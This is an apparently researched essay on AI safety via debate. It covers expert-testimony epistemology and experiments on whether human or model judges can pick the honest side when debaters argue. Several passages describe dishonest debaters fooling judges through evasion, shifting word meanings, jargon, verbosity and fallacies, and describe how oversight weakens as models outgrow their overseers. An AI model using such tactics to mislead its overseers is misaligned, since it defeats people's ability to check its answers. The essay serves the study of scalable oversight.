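| The experts' arguments | One answers every objection and the other does not |
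| Agreement from other experts | Four more doctors advise against the operation |
| Ratings by other experts, including credentials | Only one is a certified surgeon |
| Interests and biases | One earns a fee for operating |
| Track record | One has usually been right before |

Most of these sources give the judge less information in an AI debate, where the debaters are often copies of one model with the same knowledge and opposite incentives.

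### Following an argument and watching a performance

Goldman says an argument can justify a belief in two ways. In direct justification, the listener sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This is hard for a novice because much of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice either lacks the concepts to understand the words or understands the claim but lacks the evidence or skill to check it.

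Indirect justification is possible even when the listener cannot assess the premises. The listener may notice that one speaker rebuts each piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a rebuttal. A good explanation is that the first speaker knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. The listener then has a reason to accept the first speaker's conclusion without sharing that speaker's reasons for it.

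When the debaters are two copies of one model, a better performance by one cannot show that it knows more, but may show that its side is easier to defend. In one respect this is a cleaner test than a debate between people, in which a brilliant advocate may beat a mediocre one who happens to be right. But judging the debaters this way works only if the truth is easier to defend before a judge who sees only their performance.

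A judge who does not understand the question can count replies but cannot tell how good they are. If Bob objects to a claim about functors and Alice responds with a sentence about adjoints, the judge does not know whether she has answered his objection. A debater trained to win will learn to reply to every objection. Objections that get no reply, which Goldman relies on as a sign, may then become rare on both sides.

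Goldman regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's warning in the *Yale Law Journal* that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay a high price for it. Training debaters to win creates a similar problem, because it rewards any manner that persuades.

### Counting experts who are copies

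Agreement among experts counts for little if they all repeat one source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X and Y are two experts who both endorse an answer, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)].

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises a novice's belief from 50% to 80%. What Y adds depends on how independent Y is:

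| How Y forms an opinion | Factor Y adds | Novice's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of X | 4 | 94% |
| Follows X on 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones | 1.5 | 86% |
| Follows X on 80% of answers, true or false | 1 | 80% |
| Always follows X | 1 | 80% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he disputes Goldman's general principle about experts who are not independent. He considers an assumption in the formal argument illegitimate. The arithmetic still holds whenever one expert would follow another equally often whether or not the answer was true.

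A judge could ask 100 fresh copies of the debaters' model who is right. If 90 choose Alice, the judge learns that the model leans towards her answer, but a false belief shared by the copies would produce the same vote. Asking a different model would add evidence to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the certifiers accept. American courts have used expert opinion in a similar way to decide which scientific testimony a jury may hear. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test required that the principle behind the testimony had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, which also include peer review. No single criterion is decisive.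 Courts screen testimony because they assume that whatever an expert says is likely to influence jurors.

Benchmark scores are the closest thing a model has to credentials. They can show that both debaters are capable, which makes it more likely that Bob would find any flaw in Alice's case, but they can't help a judge choose between two copies of the same model. If the model knows more than any human expert, general acceptance among experts is no longer a good test of its claims.

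A novice can often discover a source's interests more easily than its expertise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader who knows no oncology can use that difference. In a debate, both sides have an equal interest in winning, so the judge has no disinterested party to prefer.

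Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A layperson in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. If somebody's predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning astronomy, that this person knows something. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. But Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often the expert witnesses have been right.

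Two copies of a model have the same track record, which may be a reason to trust the model's answers in general but does not help the judge decide which copy to believe when they disagree. Developers could instead keep a record of the debates. On questions that later become checkable, they could count how often the winner was right, or how often a debater who dodged a question was defending a falsehood. A judge could then learn how much weight to give a win or a dodge, provided that debates on questions nobody ever settles follow the same pattern.

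### What opposed interests can achieve

Both debaters have a stake in the outcome, but the conflict between them may be useful. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when competition between people with something to gain brings out all the relevant information. They assume that the information is verifiable, so an interested party can withhold a document, for example, but cannot pass off a forgery.

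Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and about what the parties want. For example, a shrewd used-car buyer who knows that the seller has an inspection report will treat silence about it as bad news, and may not need a second informant.

A naive buyer takes whatever documents appear at face value and draws no conclusion from missing ones. Adding a second informant does not necessarily help, because two dealers selling the same model may both want to hide a defect in it. But suppose the second informant gains only if the sale falls through. That informant then has a reason to produce any document that makes the car look worse, and the seller has a reason to produce any that makes it look better. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when interests are opposed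 strongly enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

The result is encouraging for debate because the zero-sum rule makes the debaters' interests completely opposed. The judge doesn't need to know in advance what evidence exists or work out what a debater's silence means. The result also explains why the cat-or-dog game, in which debaters revealed pixels they could not fake, worked much better than a debate about a hidden coin would.

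Competition helps much less when the judge is missing concepts. Suppose the rival produces a genuine report of a hairline crack in the car's subframe. The seller says the crack is harmless, and the rival says it is dangerous. The buyer can confirm that the report is real but can't interpret it, and so has to take somebody's word for what it means. If the buyer could have a mechanic test the subframe, neither party's word would matter much.

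Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when informants lose something by disclosing verifiable information, adding more of them can leave the decision maker worse off, because each reveals less when others reveal more. When informants instead lose something by hiding or falsifying information, each reveals more when others do. A strict word limit may put debaters in the first situation, since every fact they quote takes space from another argument.

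### Contradiction and evasion

A judge can spot some signs of dishonesty with little knowledge of the subject. A debater may contradict an earlier statement, avoid a question, or change the meaning of a word halfway through. To help judges use such signs, Barnes and colleagues told them to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misleading. Judges could then decide a debate on any compelling evidence that a debater had lied, which can be much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other.

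The assumption may be false in a particular debate, because both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy as long as it usually beats every dishonest strategy, however the judge decides between two dishonest debaters. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect training real systems.

Evasion was harder to spot than one might expect. In early debates on physics puzzles, debaters wrote freely and judges had to keep track of which questions each side had answered. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. To a judge who does not know the physics, this looks like a reasonable request for clarification. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a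 debate did not judge reliably.

Ambiguity caused similar trouble. One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, which they do not. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

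A judge cannot rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. The debaters had 250 characters for an argument, which is too few to define every term. Pointing out the double meaning worked only sometimes, even with concepts as ordinary as volume and displacement. Barnes and colleagues expected unfamiliar concepts to make the problem much worse.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the debate

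In the debate about primes, Bob exposed a double-counted number by questioning an earlier copy of Alice. This technique, called cross-examination, can also make a debater settle on one meaning of a word before knowing which meaning will be convenient.

In the iceberg debate, he would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. What he does next depends on the answer:

- If it means the ice alone, he attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
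- If it includes the air, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copy refuses to choose, he rephrases the question and, if necessary, quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

The judge now only has to see that Alice used different meanings in two places. This takes some understanding of both meanings, but the judge does not have to work out what happens to the water.

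Barnes and colleagues also argue that, in the idealised model, the technique extends debate from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice might make claims about a computation whose memory is too large to describe in the transcript, so her words would fit many different memory states. Bob can ask copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate about one bit at a time. If their answers are consistent, they in effect commit her to a complete computation, and Bob can trace the error to a single step. If not, he can show the judge two conflicting answers.

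The argument relies on Bob knowing how Alice would answer, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model. It is less plausible for people, who also cannot be copied. Barnes and colleagues designed a substitute with two teams of two, in which one member of each team leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed an answer to suit the argument, their absent partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the absent partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version.

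They acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination. Their rules also create a risk for honest debaters. A debater may ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so a dishonest Bob could search for the one occasion on which an honest Alice expressed herself badly. A judge who does not know the subject may mistake a slip in wording for a contradiction, while one who does would recognise it as a slip.

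### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one debater adopts a style designed to exploit a bias in the judge. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. The judges did not read the stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each model described the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other. The researchers let the models offer rival interpretations but told them not to invent evidence.

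For each of four stories, the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. The manipulated debates used four kinds of manipulation, on either side, in two versions each. The analysis covers 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the culprit.

Putting manipulations on both true and false sides separates their effect from the effect of being right. The share of judges who chose the side that spoke first was 66.9% when that side used a manipulation and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half of this gap is the main result, an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the manipulation (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

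| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept organising its case around facts from its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

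None of the four results is statistically significant alone. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind, and there is no sign in the data that one kind works better than another. The verbosity result also partly reflects content, because the longer arguments contained an additional reason.

About 51% of judges in the ordinary debates were right (37 of 72), calculated from the results Liu and colleagues report by speaking order. Guessing between the two suspects would produce about the same accuracy, although with so few judges a modest benefit from debate is possible. Accuracy in the manipulated debates was almost the same, at about 52%, because the manipulations helped true and false accusations alike. The reported figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a manipulation and about 43% when the false side did.

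### How much the experiment shows about debate

Before people saw the debates, the researchers had six language models judge every manipulated debate and its ordinary counterpart. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations chosen because they influenced model judges, and an average piece of jargon might have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, and could select for its effect on the actual judge.

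A language model also rated the quality of each side's arguments, including their logic, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. Debaters who deliberately used fallacies passed, so this general quality check did not keep out faulty reasoning.

To keep everything else equal, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal, so the opponents had no chance to respond to the manipulations. Nobody in the debate pointed out a false choice between two options or translated the jargon into plain English. The experiment shows that people do not reliably discount such tricks on their own. It is weaker evidence about whether an alert opponent could neutralise them, which debate is supposed to make possible. It also leaves open what happens when both sides use them, as two copies trained in the same way probably would.

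Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. But the order was fixed within each story, so these figures compare two stories in which the true side spoke first with two others in which it spoke second. Some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

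### Which judges resisted

After giving their verdict, participants answered questions about bias. They reported noticing bias in 55% of manipulated debates and 49% of ordinary ones, so their reports of bias hardly distinguished the two. In the manipulated debates, 30% correctly named the manipulated side and 11% also named the type of manipulation.

The 88 people who correctly named the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the trick may have helped them resist it. But since the question came after the verdict, some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Resisting a manipulation makes a judge more accurate only when the side it favours is wrong, and these 88 people were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% accuracy against 51%).

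Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience of judging debates or taking part in them made no reliable difference to accuracy. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not.

What judges based their verdict on seemed to matter more. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In one story, the thief's pointed heels had left dents in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence there were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. Nine people across the study based their verdict on a contradiction, and all were right.

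These groups are small, and the differences between them depend partly on the stories. All nine contradiction verdicts came from the easiest story, and in that story judges who cited physical evidence did worse than those who did not. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect people from manipulation, since 69% of those who did so chose the manipulated side.

Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges use checklists and structured consideration of several factors, which have reduced differences between judges' decisions in the courts. Before giving a verdict, a debate judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections. A layperson could use such a list to notice that a debater never answered a question. Assessing the evidence, however, can require knowledge the judge lacks. Everyday knowledge is enough to decide whether dents in a carpet point to the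 culprit, but not to assess a crack in a subframe.

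## Experiments that separate missing evidence from missing skill

The strongest early results for debate come from experiments in which the judge could understand the question but had not seen the facts. In 2018 few AI systems could reason better than a person, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge could not see. They describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Later experiments gave all the facts to a judge that was less capable than the debaters, and debate has helped much less reliably in these experiments.

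### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the first test, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. They then let two debating programs choose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

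This is a strong result because the liar chose half of the pixels. The liar also tried all nine false digits on each image and won if any of them succeeded. Both debaters could test their moves on the judge, running 10,000 simulations before each move. The liar was therefore searching for the judge's errors, as a trained debater would, and found one on about 11% of images when the debaters revealed six pixels.

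Many of these errors probably came from restricting the evidence to the white pixels that make up a digit. A liar could often convince the judge that a 5 was an 8, because the honest debater could not reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

The classifier already had the skill the game required, because Irving and colleagues had trained it before any debate on about 3.8 million partial images labelled with the correct digit (6.4 million for the four-pixel version). It could recognise digits and lacked only the rest of the image. A classifier that had never learned to recognise digits could not have used the revealed pixels to identify one, however well the honest debater chose them.

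### Stories that judges could skim

Most of the early experiments with text use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for one true and one false answer to each question. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations.

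The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story for 90 seconds, enough to read less than a tenth of it at ordinary speed. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit.

The writers had not responded to each other, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. A follow-up by the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read both rounds of arguments. With a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference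 is statistically significant.

A likely explanation for the lack of a benefit is that these judges lacked time rather than access to the facts. They could use the quotations to find where to look in the story. The arguments could add only an interpretation, and each came with a rival one. Bad writing does not explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and gave higher marks to arguments for true answers than to arguments for false ones.

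### Stories that judges could not see

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge, who had to rely on the debaters for information about it. The 19 participants, mostly student debaters, took turns debating and judging. Each statement could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software had verified. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for every extra round.

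Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. No separate group judged without help, but nearly all judges began close to even odds. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet accuracy in debates came within 9 points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The ceiling is below 100% because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

Missing evidence also contributed to many of the mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present something important. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Other mistakes were the judge's own, with the judge missing a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the wrongly judged debates.

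Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the students. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and it was unconvincing when it argued for false answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if its answer was false and 74% of the time if its answer was true. When a human adviser argued for a false answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

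Better AI debaters changed this result within a few months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a newer GPT-4 write 16 versions of each argument and a second model choose the most persuasive. Software again marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
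|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% accuracy suggests that people who have not read a story can still guess a little better than chance, although the test had only 47 questions. Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. When the researchers ignored verdicts with confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

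More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that, in this setting, persuasive skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side when both have it.

The judges' accuracy depended largely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only arguments or only quotations. Model judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, because free prose made it easier for the liar to mislead them. Without quotations, a liar could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

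The judges in both studies could understand any sentence a debater quoted. They knew what it means for a character to be humble or to break a promise, and only needed to learn what had happened. A verified quotation from a paper on category theory would not help a layperson who cannot understand it.

### Judges who see the same material as the debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested both missing evidence and missing skill in their 2024 study. Language models judged debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, judges saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or a weaker one.

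In one version of GPQA, the set of graduate science questions, the debaters had an article explaining the answer, and in the other nobody did. The questions were equally hard to understand in both versions, but the debaters had something to quote only in the first.

| What the judge could see | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| The question, while debaters also had an article | More accurate than answering without the article, but not than answering with it |
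| Everything the debaters could see | Mixed results, with little or no advantage for weaker judges |

Debate therefore helped mainly by getting facts from the article to the judge, and showing the judge the article worked at least as well. The small gains on the other questions went to judges who were weaker than the debaters "but not too weak", which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use debate with a judge who understands very little.

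Debate beat consultancy on every set, but the adviser in consultancy had to argue for a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested a fairer version in which one debater defended the answer it believed and the other had to oppose it. The judge was slightly less likely to accept a right answer, and much less likely to accept a wrong one, than when a lone adviser chose its own answer. An opponent can therefore make a judge more sceptical without making it more accurate than it would be judging alone.

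Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results may be weak because developers train language models to answer questions, not to judge debates. They propose training models to judge and repeating the experiment with human judges. Their study included no human judges, and the explanation would not apply to people in the same way.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found larger gains with newer models. Their judges could also see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

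They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers, for example, combines the share of wrong answers the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A judge that accepts every answer when 70% are right has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater and judge | Gain from the critic |
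|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

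The difference in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain these results. In both the first and fourth pairs, the debater's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the judge's, but only the judge in the first pair benefited from the critic.

The gains appeared when the two conditions described earlier held: the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the critic had nothing useful to add, even though it could solve more problems.

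The benefit came mostly from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic than without one, and rejected right solutions about as often. The critic could name an input that makes a program fail, or point to a grid in a logic puzzle that does not fit the proposed rule. The judge can check either claim by working through one case, which is much easier than assessing the whole solution.

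Argument after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides. They point out that longer debates might still be useful for training.

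### When the judge cannot check the critic

A judge who doesn't understand the subject easily meets the first condition. If the judge working alone would do no better than chance, almost any competent critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second condition is much harder to meet. For example, a non-programmer who hears that a program fails on an empty list may be unable to trace what the program does with one.

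The experiment does not show what happens to such a judge, because the two conditions always occurred together.

| | Judge usually checks the critic | Judge often repeats the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic better than the judge | Debate helped in three pairs | No pair tested |
| Critic no better than the judge | No pair tested | No effect in two pairs |

A judge who does not understand the question belongs in the top right cell. Suppose the critic is right about 85% of answers and the judge alone is right about 50%. A judge who always agrees with the critic will also be right 85% of the time. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so checking did not make the judges much better than the critic.

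Copying the critic would therefore have worked about as well in those pairs, but only because the critic was reliable. The critics were ordinary models following instructions, with no training to persuade the judge. If a judge agrees with everything the critic says, the critic can win with a false objection as easily as with a true one. Checking would give the critic a reason to be honest, so it matters even if it adds little to accuracy when the critic is already honest.

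Tools could help some judges meet the second condition. The non-programmer can run the program on the empty list and see whether it crashes. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence the judge can verify, and suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also warn that some of the knowledge in stronger models may be hard to confirm with any tool.

Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test both conditions before using debate to reward a model. Testing the first condition requires questions with known answers, so developers have to extrapolate the result to other questions, as they do with sandwiching.

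### Advisers who try to agree

If a weak judge cannot decide between two arguments, the debaters could try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026). Two different models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues for up to five rounds, and then the judge gives a verdict.

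The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges were small, older models that were given the whole question but usually could not answer it.

| How the judge decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to agree | 62.1% |

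Debate more than doubled the judges' accuracy, but only by showing them two candidate answers, one of which was right. A judge who picked between the two at random would be right 50% of the time, and the arguments in the debates did not improve on that. Judges did better when the models explained their answers without responding to each other.

The benefit of cooperation depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate after cooperation than after debate. The two stronger groups of judges did slightly better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. (The other pair of advisers showed a larger benefit from cooperation, but Jiang and colleagues left it out of this comparison because its judges differed too little in ability.)

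Weak judges probably gained because cooperation left them almost nothing to decide. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the verdicts were about as accurate as the advisers. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never caught it.

Choosing the stronger adviser in each pair would have worked about as well as the cooperative process. Across the whole test, the stronger model started with the right answer 64.6% of the time, while the cooperative verdicts were right 62.1% of the time. Because the advisers were different models, a judge could have used their track records to choose between them.

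Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would be a problem for debate too, but debate at least gives the opponent a reason to expose a lie, whereas here the advisers' task is to agree. Cooperation may be the better way to use models that the judge already has reason to trust, but it gives the judge no new way to tell whether they are trustworthy.

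### Wider gaps in ability

The experiments so far compare a few pairs of strong and weak models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes as the gap between strong and weak models grows. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent has about a 24% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points below has about a 9% chance.

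The study covers debate and three other contests between an overseer and the system it oversees. In one, a version of the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a single hidden enemy through discussion and voting before it eliminates too many of them. Models with higher general ratings played both roles better, but the villagers' skill rose faster with rating than the enemy's, so at least in this game, general ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving.

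As Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four contests at a given gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. An overseer that stays the same while the models improve should therefore do worse, even with debate.

A single rating also hides what the overseer lacks, which for a human judge can vary greatly from one question to the next.

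### The results side by side

| What the judge lacked | Study | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of an image | Irving and colleagues, six pixels | 59.4% with random pixels | 88.9% |
| Time to read a story | Parrish and colleagues | Most accurate with quotations alone | No clear gain from arguments |
| Time to read a story | *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* | 74.8% with quotations | 72.2% |
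| The story | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% alone, 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| The story | Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% alone, 78% with one adviser | 88% |
| An article | Kenton and colleagues | Direct answering | More accurate |
| Skill or knowledge | Kenton and colleagues | Direct answering | Mixed results |
| Skill | Elasky and colleagues | One adviser | About 7 to 16 points higher in three pairs, no clear change in two |
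| Skill or knowledge | Jiang and colleagues | 19.6% alone, 57.0% with two separate advisers | 49.2% |
| General ability | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | Not compared here | Less success as the gap widens |

The percentages are not comparable across rows because the questions, judges and baselines differ. Within rows, debate gave its clearest gains when the judge could not see the evidence. When the judge lacked skill or knowledge, the result depended on the models and the baseline.

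The value of a reply is also less certain than the theory suggests. Counter-arguments did not help the judges who could skim the story, and rebuttals did not change the verdicts on code and logic puzzles. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help their strongest model judge, and that weaker ones became less accurate after the second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) likewise reports that judges were equally accurate after one round and after two.

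Some evidence suggests that debaters' replies to each other can matter. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped after one round in 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, before either side could answer the other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with two opposing advisers who did not respond to each other. Debate led by 0.3 percentage points on easy questions (82.5% against 82.2%) and by 3.7 points on hard ones (65.7% against 62.0%).

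These results provide little evidence about debates in which each round narrows the dispute until only one small claim remains, because most of the judges read a free exchange of arguments and weighed all of it. Khan and colleagues note this difference from the original proposal, in which the judge has to settle only one part of the argument.

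## Experiments with people who do not know the subject

In 2019 Barnes and colleagues held debates that narrowed to one small claim, before judges who did not know the subject. Later experimenters took more measurements but narrowed the debates less. Each study comes close to testing a judge who has no view and no way to form one, but each differs from that case in a different way.

### Physics puzzles

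Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One is the question about the melting ice cube with an air bubble inside. They had also tried debates about a text that the judge could not see, but they preferred physics, partly because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

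The researchers had to find questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, while the debaters reliably got them right and understood why. A question about slinkies failed because, although videos show exactly how the toy behaves, neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. Other questions failed because someone preparing the dishonest case found that the wrong answer was reasonable on another reading of the question.

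The researchers first planned to have online workers read debate transcripts, and to compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be wrong. The workers rushed, so the researchers switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably. They then set a more demanding target, that judges be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate, because a small statistical lead would not show that honesty had a systematic advantage.

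The researchers never reported reaching it. They tested the rules mostly on themselves and changed them whenever somebody found a way to cheat, and the write-up gives no accuracy figure for the final version. They say only that cross-examination seems to help in practice. The physics debates therefore provide good evidence of how debates go wrong, but almost none of how often a judge would be right.

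In one of the failures, the dishonest debater set the terms of the discussion, often by dividing the problem up in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. The honest debater did worse when they spent the debate attacking this case than when they built their own and let the other side attack it. The researchers changed the rules so that each side both built a case and attacked the other's. A judge who doesn't know enough physics to see that a way of dividing the problem is unsuitable will tend to accept whichever one they hear first.

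Another failure arose when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A physicist judging the debate might still side with the perpetual motion argument, knowing how firmly energy conservation holds, but a layperson who hears both principles stated with equal confidence cannot tell which to trust.

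### Non-programmers and short programs

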